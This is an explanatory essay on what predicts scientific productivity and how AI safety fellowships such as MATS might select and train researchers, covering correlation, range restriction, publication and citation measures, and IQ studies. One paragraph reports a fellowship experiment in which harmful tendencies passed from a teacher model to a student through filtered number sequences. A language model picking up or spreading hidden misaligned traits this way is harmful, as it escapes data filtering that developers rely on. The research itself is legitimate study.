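# What predicts scientific productivity, and how to select and train AI safety researchers

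## AI safety research programmes and how to read a predictor

Scientific productivity is the amount of research a scientist produces over a given period, measured in papers, citations or results that other people use. By any of these measures, a small minority of scientists accounts for a large part of the total. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied what sets that minority apart for more than a century, examining intelligence, personality, persistence and the people a scientist associates with. Their findings matter to anyone who chooses and trains researchers, including a handful of new AI safety programmes that now select from thousands of applicants a year.

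AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail, or they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Technical researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network (interpretability), train models to behave as intended (alignment), and test models for dangerous abilities. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy.

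### How people enter the field

According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), mentored fellowships are the most common way for people from outside the field to get into a research role. The largest and best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. In summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows working with 57 mentors for ten weeks. Each fellow carries out a research project, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, usually writes a research plan halfway through, and presents the results at a closing symposium. Staff research managers also meet most fellows weekly and help when a project gets stuck. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one.

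The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered a living stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. It also welcomed technical researchers with no background in machine learning. In summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received an offer after a review in several stages, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

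Other fellowships vary the format. LASR Labs in London puts people into small teams for 13 weeks and takes each project to publication, while the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, and one project from it illustrates what fellows can produce. The fellows took a "teacher" model that preferred owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student also came to prefer owls, though nothing in the data mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the data was filtered, but only when both had started from the same base model.

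Courses come before the research programmes. ARENA, a free bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches alignment engineering to people who already know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Larkin describes it more as a way to learn the skills that research programmes expect than as a research programme itself. Other people do a PhD in a university group that works on safety, or go straight into a job. Organisations that hire directly tend to want people who can already work with little supervision, because they have few senior researchers with time to supervise.

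### How many people work in it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the usual source for the size of the field, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that only a few dozen people worked full time on the problem in 2017.

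McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on AI safety. The largest technical entries were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. The count covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out academics who work on safety without using the name, researchers who give it part of their time, and many Chinese groups. It can also undercount the groups it lists. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley appears with 10 people, but one of its own researchers would have put the number at 18.

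The analysis also overcounts in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, commenting on an earlier version, said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. The omissions probably still outweigh the overcounting. One reader noticed that all of McAleese's revisions to past years were upwards, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations and had also changed how he modelled their early years. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 may therefore come from adding organisations he had previously missed.

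Newer figures cover only parts of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that four AI companies had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese counted 15 technical staff there. Olson's count of everyone in a safety-oriented role is much broader than McAleese's count of people doing safety research full time, and hiring in the months between cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

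The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019, which was 0.3% of their total. The 2026 count, which does not yet include NeurIPS, is 999, or 8.3%. Only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with a retrievable full text had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder, even though the list included the big AI companies. These counts are rough, because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the search for links covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. Still, most published safety research seems to come from people outside the dedicated organisations, so the figure of 600 is better treated as a minimum. The fellowships are also large compared with that figure, with roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish one in 2026.

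### Reading a correlation

To choose among so many people, programme heads can draw on the psychology of science, which studies how scientists think, what their personalities are like, how people become interested in science, and why some scientists achieve much more than others. Its best-known figures are Gregory Feist, who has compared the personalities of scientists with those of other people, and of highly creative scientists with those of less creative ones, and Dean Keith Simonton, who has used biographies and publication records to follow creative careers over whole lifetimes. Most of this research is correlational, and most of it concerns established scientists in older disciplines, so anyone who applies it to newcomers in AI safety is extrapolating.

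A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise together in an exact straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose a programme tests 200 applicants, admits all of them, and two years later asks a panel to rate the research each has produced, and the correlation between test score and rating is 0.5. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for how far people differ from the average. Applicants who scored one SD above average on the test will then have research ratings half an SD above average, on average. Of the 100 applicants in the top half on the test, about 67 will be in the top half for research, compared with about 50 if the test predicted nothing.

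Because the applicants took the test at admission and did the research afterwards, 0.5 is also the test's predictive validity, the correlation between a score taken at selection and later performance. Much of the evidence in the literature is weaker. For example, when a psychologist correlates professors' questionnaire answers with the papers they have already published, the professors' careers may have shaped their answers.

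Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, here 0.25. Variance measures how much people differ in total, and a quarter of the variance in research goes along with test scores. "Explained" is a statistical term and doesn't imply that one thing causes the other. The other three quarters of the variance remains among people with identical scores, whose research still has a standard deviation 87% as large as the whole group's. Such a test therefore can't be relied on to pick out the one applicant who will do great work. But the square can also make a useful predictor look weak. A test with a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance, yet 60 of its top 100 scorers would land in the top half for research.

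No real programme admits everybody, and this makes its records misleading. Suppose that the programme had admitted only the top tenth on the test. The people it admitted would all have similar scores, so differences in score could account for little of the difference in their research, while everything else that matters to research would vary nearly as much as before. The correlation among them would fall from 0.5 to about 0.23. Psychologists call this range restriction. If u is the SD of test scores among those admitted divided by the SD among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is

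r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is about 0.41, which gives 0.206 / 0.89, or 0.23. Selecting on a single score at MATS's summer 2026 offer rate would give about 0.21. The table below applies the same arithmetic to other correlations. Its figures are approximate because they assume that both measures follow a bell curve, and real research output is far more lopsided.

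| Correlation among all applicants | Variance explained | Of 100 people in the top half on the predictor, number in the top half for output | Correlation among the top tenth on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75 | 0.37 |

The test is worth keeping even if its correlation with later research among the fellows is only 0.23. The people it admits would average almost 0.9 SD above the whole applicant pool in later research, and the correlation is weak partly because selecting on the test narrowed the range of scores among the fellows. Small cohorts also make the estimate imprecise. With 98 fellows, the size of the summer 2025 MATS cohort, an observed correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value among such fellows from about 0.03 to 0.41.

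Selecting on several traits at once distorts the correlations further. Suppose two traits are uncorrelated among applicants, each correlates at 0.5 with later research, and a programme admits the top tenth on their sum. Anyone admitted with a low score on one trait must have a very high score on the other, so among the fellows the two traits will correlate at about -0.7. Each will then correlate with research at only 0.14, though both matter as much as before. A programme that selected on a single score and kept the scores of rejected applicants can apply the formula in reverse to recover the original correlation. A programme that used several criteria needs a fuller correction, and if mentors also relied on judgements that nobody recorded, any correction is partly guesswork.

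### Predicting output and causing it

A predictor only needs to correlate with later output to be useful for admission. If applicants who have already published a paper go on to publish more than those who have not, a programme can use this to choose fellows, whether the early authors are abler, have a supervisor who still helps them, or have just spent longer in research. But this would not show that the programme could raise its fellows' later output by adding each fellow's name to a paper in the first week. If the early paper was only a sign of ability or of a helpful supervisor, doing so would add a line to their CVs but do little for their later output.

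Training people in a trait makes them more productive only if the trait is a cause of productivity, and a correlation alone is not enough to establish that. Researchers who describe themselves as persistent may publish more because they persist. They may also have learned from publishing that persistence works, or a well-run laboratory may have both made them more persistent and helped them publish more. A course in persistence would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the others.

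Selection and training therefore call for different evidence. To judge a selection measure, a programme records applicants' scores and later compares them with what the applicants produced, ideally including those it turned away. To judge training, someone has to change a trait or skill in some people, leave comparable people alone, and compare the two groups' output. Random assignment is the most reliable way to do this. When it isn't possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one group's circumstances almost at random.

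A cause of high output can be useless for selection. If a good mentor doubles a fellow's output, a programme has a strong reason to recruit good mentors, but it can't use mentorship to choose among applicants who don't have a mentor yet. Likewise, if all applicants program equally well, programming skill won't correlate with their output, however much the research depends on it.

Even a programme head who only decides whom to admit has one reason to ask why a predictor works. Once applicants learn that a programme counts papers, some will write thin papers to get in, and the number of papers will become a weaker predictor. A measure holds up better when applicants can raise it only by becoming better researchers.

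## Choosing what counts as research output

Before a programme can find out whether a test predicts research output, it has to decide how to measure output, and different measures favour different people. Wang and Barabási (2021) note in *The Science of Science* that Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, had published only 25 papers when he won a Nobel prize at 84. Higgs said that year that he wouldn't get an academic job today, because nobody would think him productive enough. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers. A programme that selected people by predicted number of papers would have chosen Erdős over Higgs.

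### Counting papers and dividing the credit

Paper counts are easy to collect, and they reflect more important things to some extent, since eminent scientists tend to have published a lot. But a count gives a thin paper the same weight as a major one, and it depends heavily on the field's customs. In US data that Wang and Barabási cite, university staff published an average of 1.2 papers over five years in history and 10.5 in chemistry. Counts can also miss work published in venues they don't cover. In 2017 the magazine US News ranked the world's computer science departments by their journal papers, although computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The Computing Research Association called the result "nonsense". A safety programme that counted only journal papers would also miss work published elsewhere.

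Counting papers also gives every co-author full credit for each one. Suppose ten researchers write ten papers in a year. If each writes one alone, each lists one new paper. If they form two teams of five, and every member signs all five of the team's papers, each lists five, though the group has still written only ten. If N researchers write P papers with an average of k authors per paper, they list an average of P × k / N papers each. This average rises with team size even when P and N stay the same.

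This seems to have happened in much of science. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) tracked researchers at Western institutions over their first ten years of publishing. The main analysis covered 90,735 people in five fields, and checks with looser criteria covered more than 200,000. The table compares those who published their first paper in 2011–2014 with those who first published in 1996–1999.

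| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Output after dividing the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | -4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | -3% |
| Health | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | -9% |

The later researchers each had their names on one or two more papers, but in every field the number of authors per paper grew faster than the number of papers. Leibel repeated the analysis in 16 ways for each field, varying the database and the rules. The small rise in chemistry disappeared, but the fall in the life sciences remained.

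The last column uses fractional counting, which means dividing the credit for a paper among its authors instead of giving each of them a full paper. In the simplest version, each of four authors gets a quarter. Leibel used a weighted version, because first authors usually do the most work and last authors, who are often the supervisors, usually do more than the people in the middle. On a four-author paper this gives 52% of the credit to the first author, 27% to the last, 15% to the second and 6% to the third. (These shares are the averages over every possible split in which the authors contribute in that order.)

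The weighted version suits a fellowship better than equal shares, since the fellow is often the first author and the mentor the last. But the weights are only guesses about a typical paper, so they can misassign credit when the first author mostly followed instructions or the third author had the key idea. Fractional counting also takes credit away from anyone who brings in a useful collaborator. Leibel's five fields don't include computer science, so the trend among AI researchers may be different. The advice that evaluators rely less on raw counts and ask what each person did on each paper still seems sound.

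### Citations, prizes and expert ratings

Citations are closer to what most people mean by impact, because they show that someone else noticed the work. But researchers also get more citations if they work in a crowded field or are already famous. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) notes that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations. Citations also take time to accumulate, so a paper that an applicant finished six months ago will have few, however good it is.

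Prizes reflect the judgement of experts who have had years to see how a discovery turned out, but they come too late and go to too few people. A programme with 100 fellows a year could run for decades without producing a Nobel laureate. A prize also usually goes to only one or two of the many people who did the work.

Expert ratings come much sooner. A month after a project ends, a panel can judge whether the question mattered, whatever form the work took. But experts tend to favour work that resembles their own, and a mentor who rates a fellow is partly rating their own project. Experts may also lean on the CV. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found that the young scientists whom Dutch grant reviewers ranked higher had more papers and citations after the competition. They had led by about the same margin before it, so the reviewers may have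 seen little that wasn't already in the publication record.

### How unequal output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemistry literature, and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². By this rule, if 1,000 authors have one paper, about 250 have two, 111 have three, ten have ten, and one has 31. Authors with between one and 31 papers then total about 1,613, and their papers total 4,027. The 5% of authors with ten or more papers wrote 30% of these, more than the 62% with a single paper, who wrote a quarter.

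Lotka's law leaves out everyone who published nothing. Zener (1968) found that at a typical large laboratory, more than a third of the staff hadn't published a paper in four years. At the other end, Wang and Barabási cite a study of more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% published every year, but this group accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with over 1,000 citations. Both figures probably exaggerate the group's share of the work, because they don't divide credit among co-authors.

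Research output is so unequal that a cohort's average depends heavily on a few fellows, which matters when a programme decides how many people to admit. The implications for whom to admit depend on why output is so unequal.

### Abilities that multiply

Some scientists publish many times as much as their colleagues, whereas in most competitive activities the best people are only slightly better than the next best. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 2016 Olympic 100 metres in 9.81 seconds, and the runner-up took 9.89. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, became interested in the differences in output between scientists while running a research group at Bell Labs.

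Shockley's explanation, published in 1957, was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write well enough, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes that the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication N is proportional to their product:

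N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at all eight factors will publish 1.25⁸ = 5.96 times as many papers, and someone who is 25% worse will publish a tenth as many. A person who never submits anything will publish nothing, however good their research is.

Large differences in output arise even though few people are better than their colleagues at everything. If the eight abilities are unrelated and people typically differ by about 25% in each, the most productive person in a hundred will publish about five times as much as the person in the middle. Taking logarithms turns the product of the abilities into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Output therefore follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. Shockley found this shape in the records of national laboratories, and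 it also fits the paper counts of more than three million authors in a later database. Distinguishing it from Lotka's law requires a very large sample.

The good fit doesn't prove Shockley right, because other things that multiply over a career, such as resources or reputation, could produce the same shape. But if he was roughly right, a short publication list may reflect a single weakness that a programme could make up for. A mentor can give a fellow a good problem, and a research manager can say when to stop and write. An applicant who is strong at everything except choosing problems could do very well in such a programme. Conversely, an applicant with four papers may have relied on a supervisor for half of the skills needed, and may produce much less alone.

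### How much of a hit is luck

Shockley's model concerns how many papers people write. Dean Keith Simonton's equal-odds rule concerns how many of them turn out to be important. In Simonton's view every paper has, on average, the same chance of becoming a hit, so the number of hits H rises in proportion to the total number of papers T:

H = ρT + u

Here ρ is the average hit rate, and u is the amount by which a particular person does better or worse than expected. If one paper in 20 becomes a hit, people with 40 papers will average two hits and people with ten will average half a hit. Individuals can have different hit rates under this rule, as long as prolific people have the same average rate as everyone else.

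*Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (Forthmann and Dumas, 2022) tested the rule on old data about 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of first-author papers correlated at 0.61 with the number of citations, and citations rose roughly in proportion to papers. But six surgeons earned clearly more citations than their number of papers predicted. An earlier ranking based on both papers and citations placed Elsberg among the ten most creative, but he fell close to the bottom of the 50 once Forthmann and Dumas adjusted for how much he had written. The sample included only eminent surgeons, so it could not include prolific scientists who never had a hit.

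In broader samples, the rule holds in some fields but not others. *Quantity and/or Quality?* reports that researchers with more papers also have more top-cited papers in almost every field. In environmental and agricultural science, the number of top-cited papers rises roughly in proportion to total papers. In the life sciences, psychology, and science and engineering, it rises faster, so prolific researchers there also have a larger share of papers that are top-cited.

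In *And, not or*, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017) compared each member of the US National Academy of Sciences with themselves across years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability between people. In years when members published more, their most-cited paper had more citations than usual and their least-cited paper had fewer. Both would happen if a productive year were simply a year with more attempts, because a larger sample tends to have a higher maximum and a lower minimum.

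If the equal-odds rule is even roughly right, the lack of a hit is almost no evidence about a young applicant. For example, if half of all applicants have a hit rate of one paper in 20, the other half have a rate of one in ten, and each applicant has written two papers, someone with no hit still has a 47% chance of belonging to the group with the higher rate. Someone with at least one hit has a 66% chance, so a hit is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

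Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to measure how much of a paper's success is due to its author. They followed 2,887 physicists whose careers lasted at least 20 years and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists did tend to have their greatest success in the first 20 years, but only because of how many papers they published at each stage.

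The model that Sinatra and colleagues built on this finding has two parts. Every project has a potential p, which is a matter of luck and comes from the same distribution for everyone. Every scientist has a personal factor Q, which stays the same throughout a career. The impact of a paper is the two multiplied together:

impact = Q × p

On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p was 0.93 and the variance of Q was 0.21. Q therefore explains about 18% of the variance in the success of a single paper, and luck explains the rest. Luck averages out over many papers. With these variances, a scientist's average over two papers would correlate with Q at about 0.56, and over 20 papers at about 0.9. Few applicants to a fellowship have written 20 papers, and their recent ones don't have ten years of citations, so Q is almost impossible to measure when a programme is choosing fellows.

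Writing more papers mainly helps scientists with a high Q. In the model, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the most cited one to reach 30 citations, and doubling the number of papers would add about seven citations to that. A scientist with a Q of 10 and 100 papers can expect the most cited one to reach 250 citations, and doubling the number of papers would add more than 50. Q and the number of papers correlated only weakly, at about 0.34. When Sinatra and colleagues ranked the physicists on five measures to see which best identified the Nobel laureates, Q came first and the number of papers came last.

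Q has limits both as a predictor and as a measure of ability. All of the physicists had stayed in academia for decades, and the model's predictions understated the uncertainty about their futures. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40. About 95% of scientists should have fallen within two standard deviations of the prediction, but only 71% did. A stable Q might also reflect a stable advantage, such as a position at a famous university. Sinatra said in Northeastern University's *New study* that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how other scientists see the output.

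Applicants are better judged by the general standard of all their work than by a single famous paper. One success could be mostly luck, but a run of three or four good projects is harder to explain that way.

### Cumulative advantage

Luck can also have lasting effects through cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and attention that produce more success. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968. It is hard to distinguish from ability, since able people would also succeed early and keep succeeding. Bol and colleagues used a natural experiment to separate the two. The main Dutch research funder ranks recent PhDs who apply for a €250,000 grant and gives it to everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above the cut-off are almost identical to those just below it, so chance largely determines which of them get the money.

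The narrow winners were more likely to win a mid-career grant later (26%, compared with 10% of the narrow losers). Over eight years they collected about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant, and 28% of them eventually became full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But they didn't publish more papers or receive more citations than the losers. Part of the funding gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners.

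The effect may be smaller elsewhere. When other researchers repeated the comparison using 109,624 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America, narrow winners were only two or three percentage points more likely to win a later grant. Again, the winners applied more often, and reviewers didn't consistently give them better scores.

Earlier grants and fellowships are therefore weaker evidence about an applicant than they look. The first award may have been partly luck, and it may have led to the next without improving the research. A reviewer who credits each award separately could be counting the same luck several times. This also suggests that programmes could, with little effort, tell the best applicants they reject how close they came and encourage them to apply again.

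The Dutch result is also evidence against the idea that early-career funding is a main reason why some scientists publish far more than others. If it were, the people who narrowly won funding should have published more papers than those who narrowly missed it, and they didn't. But the comparison covers only people near the cut-off who already had PhDs, and it is weak evidence about other early advantages, such as a good supervisor.

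### What safety research needs

These measures also don't show an AI safety programme whether the work reduces risk. A paper can get hundreds of citations from people who use its method to make models more capable. A test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may never be published. Even a useful paper may add little if another group would have published the same result a month later, which is more likely when more people work on the same research direction.

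The most detailed evidence on what the field wants comes from MATS, whose staff interviewed 31 people in early 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. MATS sorted researchers into three rough types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and open new research directions. Iterators are strong experimenters who run many experiments quickly and learn from each. Amplifiers can do research themselves but contribute most by communicating and by managing people and projects.

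Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because the teams had a long list of experiments that nobody had time to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, since most had formed around a founder who already had plenty of ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few employers wanted another Connector unless the candidate had a strong record, though academics valued Connectors more highly.

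Paper counts work best for Iterators. MATS staff wrote that if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and their work is equally good, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions is the better Iterator. Connectors may need a long time to read and argue before they produce anything useful. To recognise a good Connector, interviewees most widely favoured extended conversation with several experts, though a few thought tests of general intelligence or programming would be enough. An Amplifier's output appears mainly in other people's papers. MATS staff estimated that one manager makes it possible to hire five to ten more researchers and is responsible for about half of the team's output, but fractional counting would give that manager little or no credit.

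These interviews show what employers wanted to hire, which may not be what would reduce risk most. One reader commented that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Employers also differed. Anthropic's interpretability team said in April 2024 that managers were its most important hires, which doesn't fit the general picture for large companies. The interviews are now more than two years old, so a programme would do better to repeat them than to rely on the old ranking.

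Expert ratings are probably the least bad main measure for a safety programme. The raters should come from outside the mentor's group. They should read everything a fellow produced in the two or three years after the programme, including code and unpublished reports, and judge how much it has helped anyone make AI systems safer. For Amplifiers, they would also have to ask colleagues. Fractional counts and signs of use, such as a company adopting a method, can then serve as a check on the raters' tastes. If the ratings and the other measures disagree about most fellows, the programme should find out why before using either to choose the next cohort.

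### Paper counts when AI does part of the work

AI assistance gives programmes another reason not to rely on paper counts. Coding and writing used to limit how many papers a person could produce, and researchers now give some of that work to AI. Leibel, for example, developed the paper's argument, then used one AI model for the final language editing and another to help write the analysis code. Leibel's publication records stop in 2024, so the flat trend may not have continued since.

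Shockley's hurdles suggest how AI tools might affect paper counts, though this is reasoning from a model and not a finding. If the tools made everyone twice as fast at experiments and writing, all counts would rise and the ranking of researchers would stay the same. If they helped weak coders and writers most, those two hurdles would stop separating researchers, and differences in output would depend more on the other six, such as finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result. Counts would then be a better guide to judgement than before. But the tools also make it easier to write the thin papers that counting encourages, which would make counts a worse guide. This seems the more likely outcome wherever nobody reads the papers closely.

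An applicant with six papers in 2026 isn't comparable with one who had six in 2020, so programmes should compare applicants with others who published in the same period. Leibel asks what each co-author did, and programmes should also ask what the AI did. The contributions most worth looking for are choosing a question whose answer would change what developers do, noticing when a plausible result is wrong, and dropping a project that isn't working. AI systems may come to do these well too, so programmes would need to revisit the list with each new cohort.

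## How much weight to give intelligence and early achievement

More intelligent people tend to achieve more in science, but the link is modest. Psychologists who tested working scientists in the 1960s found almost no link between IQ and success, while others who tested gifted 13-year-olds found that the highest scorers were the most likely to have patents and papers decades later. Much of this conflict comes from whom the studies compared, and the link remains after allowing for that.

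### IQ among working scientists

Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 100 scores above 135. Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe gave 64 eminent American scientists tests that were much harder than ordinary IQ tests. Converted to a scale like that of IQ, their median scores were 166 on the verbal test, 137 on the spatial test and 154 on the mathematical test, and the lowest scores were 121, 123 and 128. The conversion is rough because it relies on a single comparison group of doctoral students. Roe's results show that eminent scientists are usually very intelligent, but she tested no ordinary scientists, so we can't tell from her study whether the eminent ones are more intelligent than their colleagues.

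Later studies compared scientists with each other. In 1966 Alan Bayer and John Folger found a correlation close to zero between the IQs of American biochemists and the citations to their work. In 1967 John Gibson and Phyllis Light published a study of scientists at Cambridge University. According to a letter in Times Higher Education, they studied 131 people and concluded that, above a threshold that varied, IQ "seems not to be related to success as a scientist".

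Range restriction could hide a modest correlation in such groups, because people with average IQs rarely become biochemists or Cambridge scientists. If IQ correlates at 0.3 with research output in the whole population, and scientists' IQs vary half as much as everyone else's, the correlation among scientists will be about 0.16. A study of 131 people will miss a correlation that small more often than not. Selection on other traits, such as drive or imagination, may shrink the correlation further.

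But range restriction probably wouldn't hide a strong correlation. If the correlation in the whole population were 0.5, it would still be about 0.28 among the scientists, and a study of 131 people would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting it. So the old studies are fairly good evidence against a large effect of intelligence, but only weak evidence against a small one.

### Children in the top 1%

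The best evidence that intelligence matters comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed several groups of very able Americans since the 1970s. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people about four years older. Nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum on a test for their own age, but their SAT scores varied widely.

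In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that more than a third of the range of human ability lies within the top 1%. They say that to find out whether differences within the top 1% matter, a study needs a hard enough test, a large sample, outcomes that few people achieve, and enough years for people to achieve them. The studies of working scientists lacked at least the large sample.

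*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% in ability, who had taken the SAT's maths section by age 13, for more than 25 years. Higher scorers might publish more only because they are more likely to get a doctorate, so Park and colleagues compared people with the same level of highest degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, those with higher scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication than others with the same level of degree.

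A single publication is a low bar, though, and people with the same level of degree can still choose different careers. A result like this may reveal more about who goes into research than about who is productive once there. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a rarer outcome. Eighteen SMPY participants had obtained tenure-track posts in maths or science at one of the top 50 American universities. As children they had averaged 697 on the maths section, where 700 marked the top one in 10,000, and the lowest had scored 580. (SMPY had recruited some children precisely because they scored above 700, which raises the average.)

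Children who scored in the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning were only about one and a half times as likely as those in the top 1% to become tenured professors at research universities. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports a share of 4.1% for two groups from the top 1%, four decades after testing. Lubinski and Benbow report a share of 6% for two groups from the top one in 10,000, three decades after testing. It was 7.5% among 320 people in SMPY and 4.3% among 259 people in a similar programme at Duke University. The true advantage is probably somewhat larger, because the higher scorers had had less time. But many of them never wanted to be professors. One argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, and another is a professional poker player.

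What the children were best at also predicted the kind of work they went on to do. *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) followed 677 of them for 35 years, and counted as eminent those with careers such as full professor at a research university or senior judge. Those who became eminent in science and technology had tended at 13 to be better at maths than at verbal reasoning, and to care more about theoretical questions. In another group of 563, SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variance in the field of people's publications or patents, and a test of spatial reasoning explained a further 7.5%. People who published in science tended to have done well on the maths, verbal and spatial tests. These percentages concern which field people contributed to, not how much they contributed.

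### Doctoral students at the best universities

Fellowship applicants are more like doctoral students than gifted children. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) followed 714 people who in 1992 were first- or second-year doctoral students in science and engineering at US universities ranked in the top 15 for their subject. After 25 years, 152 of them (21%) met the study's definition of a leader. Most of the 152 had tenure at a research university, and others qualified by publishing at least 75 papers, winning large grants or reaching a senior post in government or industry.

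The students had all taken the GRE, the standard admissions test for American graduate schools. According to the supplement to *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, male leaders scored 0.16 SD higher than other men on the three parts combined, and female leaders scored 0.09 SD higher than other women. Neither gap was statistically significant. But about 30% of the men had the maximum mark on the quantitative part, so that part couldn't distinguish between them.

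The men's gap of 0.16 SD amounts to a correlation of about 0.07. If the spread of scores in this elite group was 40% of the spread among all applicants, the correlation among applicants would be about 0.17. Because the sample was small, the true correlation among applicants could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The study therefore can't show that ability is unimportant among elite students, but it also gives a programme little reason to choose between two strong applicants by their test scores.

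Leaders and others differed more in how many hours they worked. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4, a gap of 0.77 SD. Female leaders worked 51.9 hours and other women 46.0, a gap of 0.5 SD. These hours are partly a result of success, since an assistant professor who wants tenure has to work long hours.

Early research experience is more useful, because it came before admission. In the supplement's tables, 35% of leaders and 21% of the others had done an independent research project at high school, and 92% of leaders and 81% of the others had taken part in research as undergraduates. The leaders were no more likely to have entered a maths or science contest or special programme before university (51% compared with 58%). McCabe and colleagues saw no clear overall difference in educational background. Anyone who compares dozens of experiences will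 find some gaps by chance, but the high-school gap is larger than chance would usually produce across that many comparisons. Students who seek out research early may simply be those who enjoy it, which is useful to know about an applicant.

### Is there a point where more intelligence stops helping?

Popular versions of Gibson and Light's threshold claim usually put the threshold at an IQ of about 120. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold in four long-running surveys of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They related ability in youth to later education, work, health and social life, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could flatten or turn down. If a threshold existed, the curve would fit much better. It explained an extra 0.1% of the variance on average, and they found no level above which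 higher scores stopped helping or did harm.

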